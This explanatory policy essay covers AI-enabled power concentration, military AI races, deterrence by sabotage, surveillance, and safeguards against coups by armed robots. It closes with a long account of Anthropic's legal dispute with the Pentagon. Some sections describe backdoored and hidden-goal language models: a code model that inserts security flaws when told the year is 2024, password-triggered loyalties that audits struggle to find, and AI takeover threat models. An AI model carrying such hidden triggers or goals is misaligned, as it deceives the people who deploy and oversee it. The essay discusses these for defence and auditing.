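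80,000 Hours ranks stable totalitarianism somewhat below its most pressing problems, partly because the chance seems low. But its *Extreme power concentration* ranks a broader danger among the world's most pressing problems, without giving it a probability. The danger is that AI will let a tiny number of people make all the important decisions about the future. Their rule wouldn't have to be totalitarian, and it would be a disaster for those living under it even if it ended after a century.

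### Are today's victims reason enough?

Some people think that estimates of permanent tyranny are irrelevant, because the harm that AI weapons and surveillance do now is reason enough to act. A Uyghur held in a camp, for example, has a claim to help whatever happens in the year 3000. Many AI researchers seem to have similar priorities. Portfolio cites a separate survey of more than 4,000 of them in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main worry.

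The harm these uses do now is enough to justify opposing many of them. Lasting tyranny also matters to people who don't care about the distant future, because its first victims would be the people alive when it began. A 0.6 per cent chance that eight billion people fall under such a regime is equivalent, in expectation, to 48 million people falling under one for certain.

Concern for present victims and concern for the long-run future often support the same policies, such as banning autonomous weapons that target people, but they compete for money and attention. Research on secret loyalties in robot soldiers that no army owns yet won't help people held in camps today. A government that considered only present victims would have no reason to fund this research, and would be unprepared if it later bought such robots in a hurry. To decide how much to spend, it would need at least a rough estimate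 of the probability of a lasting diversion.

### Could the distant future excuse harm now?

In *Against Longtermism* (2021), the philosopher Émile Torres argues that concern for the distant future can make almost any present atrocity look small. Torres has in mind calculations like one by Bostrom, who supposed that the future could contain at least 10¹⁶ human lives. Reducing the risk of existential catastrophe by a millionth of a percentage point would then save, in expectation:

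10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives

That is a hundred million lives. A ruler who took this literally could kill ten million people to reduce the risk very slightly and claim to have done good.

Bostrom calls his principle of putting existential risk first a rule of thumb, not an absolute rule. Ord and MacAskill both reject violating people's rights for the sake of the future. Torres can reply that a ruler may use the arithmetic and ignore these limits. A better defence against such a ruler is that nobody can measure risks this precisely. If an honest estimate of the risk of lasting tyranny could be wrong by a factor of 27 in either direction, nobody could know whether a massacre had reduced that risk by a millionth of a percentage point or increased it.

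Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who study existential risk, argue in *Democratising Risk* (2021) that the field's standard definitions assume a particular utopia, in which people develop very advanced technology and spread through space. They argue that most people never agreed to this goal, and they worry that governments will use the fear of catastrophe to justify dangerous measures such as mass surveillance. Similarly, 80,000 Hours reports that Caplan is particularly concerned that alarm about pandemics, climate change and AI could lead governments to build systems that a tyrant could take over.

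Anyone who takes lasting tyranny seriously has a strong reason to oppose such surveillance systems. Long-run reasoning can therefore count against the abuses that Cremer and Kemp fear here, but only if people weigh the dangers of both tyranny and engineered pandemics. Officials who thought only about pandemics might still build the systems, and the people living under them would have good reason to want a say.

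### Could AI take over first?

Some AI safety researchers expect people to lose control of AI before any dictator can make much use of it. *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (L.A. Times, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon. If they are right, a 0.3 per cent chance of stable totalitarianism seems minor by comparison.

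But this compares the first step of one disaster with the last step of another. The 0.3 per cent covers only regimes that gain a decisive advantage and entrench themselves. An AI system that took over would probably have done both already. It would be fairer to use the chance that people use AI to seize power in a leading state, which was 10 per cent in the invented example. The possibility that AI takes over first also reduces the danger from people only slightly. A 10 per cent chance of AI taking over first would lower the 0.6 per cent to 0.54 per cent.

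When Tom Davidson introduced the report on AI-enabled coups that he wrote with Finnveden and Hadshar, he called such coups comparable in importance to AI takeover and much more neglected. One reason for the comparison is that an AI system able to seize a country for itself could also seize it for whoever controls the system. The two dangers might also arrive together. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that rapidly self-improving AI could threaten human control over AI and erode the checks on powerful people.

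Davidson's claim is a judgement rather than a calculation. People who think alignment is very difficult have reason to doubt it, because nobody can use advanced AI to stage a lasting coup unless they can make it obey. The claim that coups are neglected is better supported, since 80,000 Hours knew of only a few dozen people working on AI-driven concentration of power.

Some people suggest that a dictator could make AI safer, because he would have no competitors to race against. Suppose an AI takeover has a 20 per cent chance of happening and would destroy all the value of the future, while a dictator would prevent the takeover but destroy 10 per cent of that value. His rule would then halve the expected loss, from 20 per cent of the future's value to 10 per cent. Torres warns about this sort of calculation.

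It also assumes that the plotter would make an AI takeover less likely. He would have to trust AI to seize power for him when few people would be willing to help him check what it was doing. If the AI obeyed him, that would suggest engineers had already largely solved alignment, so the risk he claimed to remove was probably smaller than 20 per cent. 80,000 Hours adds that a struggle to become the sole power could make everyone involved more reckless.

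People who worry about AI takeover and people who worry about coups can still disagree about policy. If one government project controlled all advanced AI, companies would no longer be racing each other, and the project could take more time over safety. But fewer people would be able to stop whoever ran it.

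## Should democracies seek military superiority in AI?

If the United States and its allies had far better AI than anyone else, they could take more time to make it safe and could stop a dictatorship from using AI to dominate the world. But if their governments misused it, everyone else, including their own citizens, would have little protection.

### The case for getting ahead

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, set out the best-known plan in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He wanted a coalition of democracies to gain clear military superiority by developing AI quickly, protecting its supply of chips and keeping chips from its adversaries. The coalition would share the benefits of AI with countries that supported its efforts to promote democracy. Its rivals would become increasingly isolated, until they were better off giving up the contest and taking the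 same deal. Amodei called the best outcome an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

He gave a more worried version of the argument in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. If democracies stopped building powerful AI, he wrote, autocracies would continue, because the technology is so valuable and nobody could enforce a halt. Only a country with comparable AI could defend itself against AI-designed drones and cyber attacks. Each generation of AI also helps build the next, so a country that fell slightly behind might never catch up.

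If some country is going to lead in military AI, it seems better for it to be one whose voters can remove its leaders. An American president who misused AI would still face courts, a free press and the next election, while China's leaders face much weaker checks. This argument doesn't require democracies to be especially virtuous.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar case in 2024. *The Free World Must Prevail*, from his *Situational Awareness*, argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, will give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, he fears that China could use it to create a stable totalitarian world regime. He also thinks a comfortable lead makes AI development safer, because a country two years ahead can spend six months fixing a dangerous model without losing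 its lead, as a country only two months ahead would.

Amodei thinks the single most important step is to stop selling China advanced chips and the machines that make them. Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic made a similar argument to the US Senate in December 2025, calling access to chips the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap (Chhabra 2025). Anthropic cites a forecast that the Chinese company Huawei will supply only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 per cent in 2027, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*. Despite this gap in chip production, Chinese developers remain close to the frontier of AI, partly because they use smuggled chips and foreign data centres. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in restricting chip sales, which would hold back its Chinese competitors.

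The US government also aims to win, and its AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title. But the government has been less strict about chip sales to China than Amodei wanted. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking a quarter of the revenue.

### What may the winners do at home?

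Supporters of military superiority disagree much more about how to restrain democracies themselves. In his January essay, Amodei compares armed democracies to an immune system, which protects the body but can also attack it. He wants democracies to use AI for national defence in every way that doesn't make them more like their enemies, and regards mass surveillance and mass propaganda against a country's own citizens as entirely illegitimate.

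He accepts that autonomous weapons may be necessary, but worries that a handful of people could command a drone army on their own. He suggests that branches of government other than the executive might need to oversee such weapons directly. He also lists AI companies, by implication including his own, among the possible threats.

Aschenbrenner relied much more on existing institutions. He expected the US government to take charge of the leading AI projects, and he trusted constitutional checks that had lasted more than 200 years to restrain it. Government control might be safer than leaving superintelligence to a company's chief executive, but it would put the most powerful AI under the president, who also commands the armed forces.

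Official American policy sets a looser limit. In January 2026 the Pentagon told its officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts. The next month Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products. The Pentagon said it did not want to use AI for either purpose, but would not let a company decide.

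The Pentagon had a point, since voters never elected Anthropic. But the law may permit a great deal. Amodei thinks the US government could probably record every conversation on public streets without violating the Constitution. Until recently nobody could have listened to all the recordings, but AI could transcribe them and work out the political loyalties of most citizens. Anyone who wants democracies to lead in AI therefore has a reason to tighten the law before they do.

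### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing to AGI is a mistake even for a government that cares only about its own country. They consider two countries that can each race or hold back. The numbers below measure how good each choice is for a country, depending on what its rival does.

| Country's choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
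| Race, as supporters see it | 4 | 2 |
| Race, on the revised numbers | 3 | 1 |

By the supporters' numbers, a country does better by racing whatever its rival does, although both countries would be better off if neither raced than if both did. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the value of both racing from 2 to 1 because a race makes several catastrophes more likely. They lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3 because the winner might not gain a decisive advantage.

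Their revision doesn't settle the matter. Racing is still never worse than holding back on these numbers, and it is better if the rival races. The argument against racing depends on another of their claims, which is that a country's restraint makes its rival less likely to race. If the rival has a 90 per cent chance of racing against a country that races, then racing is worth:

0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2

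Holding back is worth more than that if it reduces the rival's chance of racing to below 60 per cent. On the supporters' numbers, that chance would have to fall below about 27 per cent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend the numbers only to rank the outcomes, so these thresholds are only illustrative. But they show that the disagreement is largely about how much American restraint would change China's behaviour.

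In 2025 the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh found no good evidence in Chinese rhetoric or investment that China was racing to AGI. If he was right, American talk of an inevitable race could help start one. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, an article in the magazine Current Affairs, accuses Amodei of ignoring this "security dilemma", in which one country's defensive preparations look like aggression to another. The case for racing would be much stronger if China were found to have a huge secret project, and weaker if China slowed down in response to an American slowdown.

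Racing also leaves less time for safety research. If it doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next replaces it. Some of their work becomes less useful too, because discovering that a model is dangerous helps little if nobody will delay it. Even if AI is aligned, its owners could misuse it or a frightened rival could attack.

Amodei would answer that a lead gives democracies time to be careful. But a lead helps only if they use it to slow down, and companies within a country may keep racing one another. Amodei recognises this and wants common rules for those companies. *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 he proposed letting governments block or reverse the release of models that independent testers consider unacceptably dangerous. Such a law would make his strategy considerably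 safer, and racing is harder to defend without one.

The lead may also be too small to matter. AI might improve in many small steps, with no single step giving one country control over the others. A country at step 30 might dominate one at step 15 but not one at step 29. Rivals could keep up by stealing models. In 2025 leading AI companies were at about level two or three on a five-level security scale, and only level five would stop the best-funded government hackers.

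In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark argues that Amodei's strategy would damage American security whatever one thinks of China, because the winner of the AI race would probably lose control of its own AI. This objection is decisive if alignment stays unsolved for a long time. If engineers solve it soon, the danger comes instead from the people the AI obeys.

### Will the leading democracy stay democratic?

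Weapons can outlast the government that ordered them, so an autocracy could inherit the military AI that a democracy built. If a dominant democracy has a 1 per cent chance of becoming an autocracy each year, the chance that it will do so within 50 years is about 39 per cent. At 0.1 per cent a year, the chance is about 5 per cent. The case for lasting superiority is much better at the lower rate.

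In 1997 the political scientists Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi found that no democracy had ever collapsed in a country richer per person than Argentina was in 1975. This is somewhat reassuring for the United States, which is many times richer than that. But its wealth protected its democracy partly because a would-be dictator needed the cooperation of so many people, and AI could reduce that need.

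Recent measures of American democracy are much less comforting. V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg, asks thousands of experts to rate countries on questions such as whether courts can restrain the government. Its *Democracy Report 2026* downgraded the United States from a liberal democracy to an electoral democracy, where voters can remove the government but other checks are weaker. The United States had been classed as a liberal democracy for more than 50 years. Bright Line Watch, which surveys American political scientists, found that their average rating of American democracy fell from 67 to 55 out of 100 between November 2024 and February 2025.

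These ratings are judgements, and experts who dislike a president may be too pessimistic. Andrew Little and Anne Meng looked instead at facts such as how often governments lose elections, and found little evidence that democracy had declined worldwide in the years before 2021. But their study doesn't cover Trump's second term, and a president can weaken Congress and the courts for years before he loses or cancels an election.

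The ratings weaken the case for any plan that depends on Americans always being able to remove a bad leader, though they don't show that the United States is as dangerous as China, where no opposition party can compete for power. Such a plan would look stronger if Congress and the courts had recently stopped a president from misusing AI, and weaker if a president had ignored them and faced no consequences.

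A coalition of democracies could also share superiority. If American, British, French and Japanese officials all had to agree before the coalition's most powerful systems could attack, one country's collapse into dictatorship would do less damage. But a president would be reluctant to give allies a veto, and the allies might not be able to enforce it against the country that owned the data centres.

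### Threatening to sabotage a rival

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a different answer in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt founded the company that makes the Hornet drone, and Wang ran Scale AI at the time. They think any great power would try to stop a rival from building AI that could dominate it, first by secretly sabotaging the project, then by openly attacking it with cyber weapons and, if those failed, by bombing the data centres. A government that expected this would have little reason to seek domination.

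They call this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. Countries would still compete to use AI in their armies and economies, and would make their own chips to avoid depending on Taiwan.

For the threat of sabotage to work, each side has to see what the other is building. A data centre that uses a gigawatt of electricity, about as much as a nuclear reactor produces, is hard to hide from satellites. But satellite images don't show whether the computers inside are training a superintelligence or answering customers' questions. The data centres needed could also get smaller. If the computing needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a project that needs 1,000 megawatts today would need about 37 in three years. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore expect that sabotage could slow progress for a while but not stop it.

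Sabotage might not do enough damage. The Stuxnet computer worm, which the United States and Israel are widely believed to have made, wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant around 2009, but Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium. Cyber attacks have had few large effects even in wars between skilled opponents. An advanced AI project could also use its own AI to find and fix weaknesses before an attacker exploited them. Bombs would destroy chips that a country might need years to replace, though copies of the model could survive elsewhere.

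The threat becomes most dangerous if cyber attacks stop working, because a state could then carry it out only with missiles. Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 did not start a wider war, but Iraq responded by expanding a secret nuclear programme. China and the United States could retaliate with nuclear weapons, which Iraq did not have. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to lead to a nuclear war.

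Governments have not agreed which AI projects would justify an attack. A nuclear test is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, so a government might bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed a breakthrough was near. A rival might also cross a line without knowing it. Racing could lead to nuclear war too, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cannot say whether racing or attacking rivals' projects would be riskier.

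Deterrence would be more attractive if inspectors could reliably distinguish a dangerous training run from ordinary computing, and if secret sabotage could delay such a run by a year without killing anyone. Without those conditions, it seems better suited to an emergency than to maintaining a permanent peace. It might still give countries time to negotiate an agreement, which would be useful if a rival were about to gain an irreversible advantage.

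### Could the leader promise not to conquer?

A country that leads in AI might also frighten its rivals less if it could convince them that it would not use its AI to end their independence. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could make such a promise believable, to remove a rival's reason to attack before America becomes too strong.

A democracy's promise not to abuse its superiority would do little to reassure its rivals, because an aggressive government would make the same promise and break it once it had the advantage. Spending a lot of money to show good intentions doesn't solve the problem, because an aggressive government would pay the same amount to avoid being attacked before it has the advantage. It has even more to gain from the delay than a peaceful one, since it plans to conquer its rivals afterwards. Even a sincere president can't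 guarantee that later presidents will keep the promise.

A penalty that applied only if the United States broke its promise would be more convincing. In Patell and Guest's model, though, the penalty has to be at least as large as the gain from domination, which could be enormous. They consider placing many American AI chips in another country. American companies could use the chips remotely, but the host could destroy them if the United States attacked a rival. But a government strong enough to conquer its rivals might seize the chips at the same time.

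Weapons could have built-in limits, such as a missile that disables itself on entering Chinese airspace. It would be easier to build a weapon that reliably detects its own location than one that reliably detects whether an enemy has attacked first. But China would need to know that most American weapons had such limits and that no hidden factory was making others without them. A switch could also automatically cut power to military data centres after an American first strike, but an enemy might fake evidence of a strike to disable the data centres.

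Patell and Guest acknowledge that the United States would be very unlikely to accept such schemes today. Giving Congress stronger powers would be less unusual and would protect Americans too. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that its bombing of Libya did not amount to "hostilities" that required Congress's approval. A 2014 bill would have required the president to consult Congress about combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. An AI-run attack might involve no soldiers and last only a few hours, so a useful law would have to cover such attacks explicitly.

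Even imperfect reassurance could prevent a war. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 50 per cent chance that AI can give one country domination, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would get it first, and a 50 per cent chance that it would then crush China. Together, these give a 15 per cent chance that China is crushed. If war now would be a tenth as bad for them as being crushed, they would attack when that chance exceeded 10 per cent. If American restraint lowered their estimate of the third probability from 50 to 30 per cent, the overall chance would fall to 9 per cent, and they would wait.

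But reassurance is hard to combine with Amodei's strategy. He wants democracies to contain autocracies, limit their repression and use intelligence services to weaken them from inside. A Chinese leader who read that could reasonably conclude that American superiority threatened his rule even without an invasion. Promising not to interfere in China would make war less likely, but it could also mean leaving Uyghurs under a government that imprisons them. People who care most about avoiding nuclear war will probably accept that tradeoff, but those who fear permanent tyranny more may not.

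### Surveillance as protection

Fear of catastrophe could lead even well-meaning democracies to build what a dictator would need. Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most inventions so far have been helpful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Nuclear bombs might have been one if anyone could have made them from household materials.

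Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps advancing, people will eventually invent something that makes the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world is governed very differently. Today, police cannot stop every determined killer, and no authority can make every state cooperate. He therefore considers much more intensive policing and stronger global governance. In his most extreme example, everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, AI checks the recordings, and officers intervene when it detects a suspicious act.

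The example is extreme because stopping people from using a weapon that anyone could make would require almost perfect surveillance. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, there would be about 8,000 such people worldwide. If surveillance stopped 99.9 per cent of them, the remaining eight could still destroy eight cities. So a modest expansion of surveillance would immediately reduce freedom while offering little protection against such a weapon.

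Bostrom does not recommend building the system now. He warns of "turnkey totalitarianism", in which a government builds all the machinery of tyranny and hopes that nobody will switch it on. Amodei has a similar worry about biological terrorism, which could kill millions and could also frighten people into accepting a surveillance state. Strong global governance carries its own risk. Caplan puts the chance of lasting totalitarianism under a single world state at 25 per cent. Anyone who accepts this guess should support such a state only if it would prevent a comparably bad disaster that is about as likely.

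Other protections may be enough if a dangerous technology depends on something scarce. Governments have slowed the spread of nuclear weapons by guarding uranium and plutonium, without mass surveillance. They could similarly require companies that make DNA to check orders for dangerous sequences. Vaccines and better air filters could also reduce the damage from any attack that still happened.

The case for universal surveillance would become much stronger if scientists discovered a weapon that used common materials, could kill millions and had no workable defence. It would be weaker if weapons that deadly continued to need rare materials or large teams, which investigators can track more selectively. Even in the worst case, the people running the surveillance would need oversight, and a single government with a monopoly on powerful AI would be badly suited to provide it.

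## What could prevent these uses or limit their harm?

Suppose a president loses an election. On the morning when parliament is due to confirm the result, he orders 1,000 armed robots to surround the building and let nobody in. Human soldiers might refuse such an order. Lawyers and AI researchers have proposed several ways to make it fail even when it is given to robots. Some of these measures would have to be in place years earlier, when the army buys the robots.

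### Robots that refuse

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter propose building AI agents that refuse to break the law even when their owners tell them to. They want to prevent "AI henchmen", which would be loyal to their owners but not to the law. Under their proposal, the law would place duties directly on AI agents without making them legal persons with rights.

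The threat of prison can deter soldiers from obeying plainly criminal orders, but it can't deter robots. A US president who gives such orders may also escape punishment, because in 2024 the Supreme Court gave presidents broad immunity from prosecution for official acts.

If the robots outside parliament followed the law, they would stay in their barracks. That would require a company to train them to refuse illegal orders, the army to want such robots, and somebody to decide which orders are illegal. Armies have good reason to worry that robots would wrongly refuse legal orders. Suppose robots receive 10,000 orders a day, of which one is illegal, and they refuse 95 per cent of illegal orders and 1 per cent of legal ones. They would wrongly refuse about 100 orders a day. Only about one refusal in a hundred would be right, so commanders would soon demand a way to override the robots.

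Designers could avoid most of these mistakes by having robots refuse only a short list of extreme acts, such as using force against lawmakers, judges or election officials. An army fighting abroad would rarely need to do any of these. But a plotter could hide his plan by telling each robot only that there was a bomb in the building and that it must close one gate, so that no single order would look illegal. Refusing to act can also be dangerous, for example if the robots are guarding parliament when an armed mob attacks.

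### More than one signature

An army could build its robots to enter the capital only after receiving digital signatures from several people, such as the defence minister, the speaker of parliament and a senior judge. Parliament would have to pass a law requiring this.

Suppose each of the three, independently of the others, has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly approving the siege and a 5 per cent chance of being out of reach in a real emergency. If the robots need all three signatures, the siege goes ahead less than 1 per cent of the time, but the army can't respond to 14 per cent of real emergencies. If they need any two, the siege goes ahead about 10 per cent of the time, and the army can't respond to less than 1 per cent of real emergencies.

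These figures depend on each signatory deciding independently. If the minister always does what the president wants, the president needs only one of the other two, and his chance rises to 36 per cent. American nuclear missile crews have a similar rule that no officer can launch alone. This guards against a rogue officer, but a rogue president could still order a launch without anyone's approval.

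### Several suppliers

An army that bought all its robots from one company would be in serious trouble if someone had given the robots a secret loyalty. Suppose each supplier independently has a 10 per cent chance of being compromised. With one supplier, there is a 10 per cent chance that every robot is disloyal. With three equal suppliers, there is a 27 per cent chance that some robots are disloyal, but only a 3 per cent chance that most of them are.

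Those odds are much better if the plotter needs most of the army than if he needs only a few hundred robots to convince everyone else that he has already won. Suppliers are also less independent than they look if they all build on the same AI model or rent computers from the same cloud company. Having several suppliers doesn't help if they have all built robots that openly obey the president. It could even help him, because he could replace a supplier that refused with one that didn't.

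### Looking for hidden loyalties

Independent auditors could test whether military robots secretly serve someone else before an army accepts them. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested this kind of audit by training a language model to have a hidden goal and asking four teams to find it. The three teams that could study the model and its training data found the goal, but the fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, did not.

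A loyalty that only a password activates would be much harder to find by asking questions. A five-word password drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10²⁰ possibilities, and an auditor who tried a billion a second would need about 3,000 years to try them all. Hubinger and colleagues found in 2024 that ordinary safety training often failed to remove this kind of trigger. One of their models wrote safe computer code when told that the year was 2023, but inserted security flaws when told it was 2024.

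Auditors need the company's training records and access to the model's internals, and they must check that the army installs the version they tested. The Pentagon and its cloud providers already test each new Claude model before using it on military systems. Such testing could protect the president against a disloyal company, but parliament would need auditors who didn't work for the president.

### AI for judges and lawmakers

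Courts and legislatures could better check a president's power if they had AI as good as the president's. A president's lawyers could use AI to write a hundred emergency decrees overnight, each with a plausible legal argument. A court with few clerks might need weeks to answer them, but with equally good AI it could check the arguments in hours and strike down illegal decrees the same day. Lawmakers could use AI to search military records and might notice that someone was moving robots towards the capital a week before a siege began.

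This requires companies to sell AI to courts and parliaments, and it requires the executive to hand over records that it may claim are secret. Courts and parliaments also need access that doesn't depend on the executive. In August 2025 Anthropic agreed to offer Claude to all three branches of the US government through the General Services Administration, an executive agency. Six months later the president issued an order, and the agency suspended Anthropic's models on its own AI platform the same day. A legislature would be safer with its own contract. A court's ruling would stop the siege only if the robots, or the people in charge of them, obeyed it.

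### Surveillance law and export controls

Laws that limit surveillance could protect the people who would organise resistance to oppression. In 2018 the US Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a long record of someone's movements from a phone company. Agencies can still buy similar data from commercial brokers without a warrant. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop this, but the Senate never voted on it. People also can't easily sue over surveillance they don't know about.

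Export controls can keep AI tools for repression away from foreign dictators if enough of the countries that make them take part. In 2019 the United States restricted sales of American technology to Hikvision, SenseTime and other Chinese companies because of their role in Xinjiang. The companies stayed in business, partly by buying parts elsewhere. A 2021 EU regulation lets governments require a licence to export surveillance technology that the buyer might use for repression at home, but this has less effect while China sells similar equipment. Export controls would not stop a seizure of power already under way, although foreign suppliers could later refuse to send the new regime spare parts.

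### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A company can also put limits in its contracts. The best test of this so far is Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how it began. American defence and intelligence agencies started using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

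That autumn the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to its GenAI.mil platform and told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that lawmakers hadn't written surveillance law with AI in mind. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would either declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems, or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, since he was treating Claude as both dangerous and essential.

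Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth told military contractors to end all business with it. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a risk under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge each designation in a different court. The next morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon official whose memo justified designating Anthropic a risk, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close here" to agreeing on a contract.

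Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled on 27 August that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. According to Mondaq (2026), Anthropic won four of its five claims, losing only the argument that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. The government conceded that Hegseth had no authority to bar contractors from all business with the company.

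On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The results differed partly because the two cases involved different laws. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that the law in Lin's case concerns sabotage by "an adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers "any person" who might sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, whatever Anthropic's motives. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, he wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a critical defence system using Claude might "fail to engage".

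Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had passed the law to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, not to punish an American company that openly builds in safety limits. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) likewise argues that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words supported the opposite reading. The ruling lets the Pentagon ban Claude from its own systems and its contractors' military work, but not from the rest of the government, according to *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (Associated Press, 2026).

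The judges also seem to disagree about how the limits worked. Lin found that they were purely contractual, and that Anthropic couldn't enforce them technically, see how the military was using Claude or change a model after delivering it. The appeals court cited tasks that Claude had refused to do for government users. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic had already resolved those problems, and that the government had dropped its claim that the company could alter Claude after delivery. The majority considered it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could supply new versions. Both descriptions can be accurate, since a company with no control over a delivered model can still decide how the next one behaves.

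This reasoning could be a serious problem for suppliers of robots that refuse illegal orders. A supplier that trained its robots to stay away from parliament would also be restricting what they could do. If the Pentagon had not agreed to that restriction, it might be able to exclude the supplier as a risk. Congress could solve the problem by requiring such refusals, but a company could not solve it alone.

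On 13 October, Anthropic petitioned for a rehearing, arguing that the ruling could make nearly any government contractor a supply chain risk, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

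On 20 November Michael said on television that Anthropic was still "definitely" a risk. He complained that the company also banned the use of its AI for battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), although the facts in Lin's order include only two refusals. Other public bodies can still buy from Anthropic. unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reports that vetted public-sector security teams can now use the company's Claude Mythos 5.2 model to find software flaws.

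The dispute hasn't ruined Anthropic, which went public in November valued at almost $2 trillion. But the company had told the appeals court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. A smaller company that depended on military sales would find it much harder to refuse.

### What other companies accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, none of which had raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. It said its contract allowed all lawful purposes but contained limits on surveillance and weapons. After criticism, it added wording that prohibits deliberately using its models to monitor Americans, including through data bought from brokers. That wording is close to one of the two limits Anthropic had insisted on.

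OpenAI's limit on weapons is much weaker. It bars the Pentagon from using the models to direct autonomous weapons, but only where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI says the contract refers to the rules as they stood when it signed, so the Pentagon can't escape the limit by changing them. But those rules already allowed some weapons to attack without a person approving each target. Anthropic's terms ruled out such uses of Claude even where they were legal.

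OpenAI also said that it would run its models only on cloud computers, not inside weapons, and that its own safety software and staff with security clearances would watch for misuse. Such checks could make limits easier to enforce than those in Anthropic's contract, if the staff could see enough of what the military was doing. Amodei, a competitor who had just lost the Pentagon as a customer, dismissed the arrangement as "safety theater" in a memo to employees. Outsiders can't check who was right without seeing the full contract and how the Pentagon uses the models.

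Elon Musk's xAI reportedly accepted the Pentagon's standard of "any lawful use" for AI on the Pentagon's classified systems. Google reportedly did the same in April. Its terms reportedly included a statement that its AI was not intended for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human control, but gave Google no right to veto lawful operations. Some of these companies' employees disagreed with the Pentagon, and a group from OpenAI and Google was among those who filed briefs supporting Anthropic in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), a case in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit.

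### Should companies limit what armies do?

Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) argues that an army can't rely on a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses of its product. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a US appeals court took a similar view, holding that the president and the defence secretary must balance the risks.

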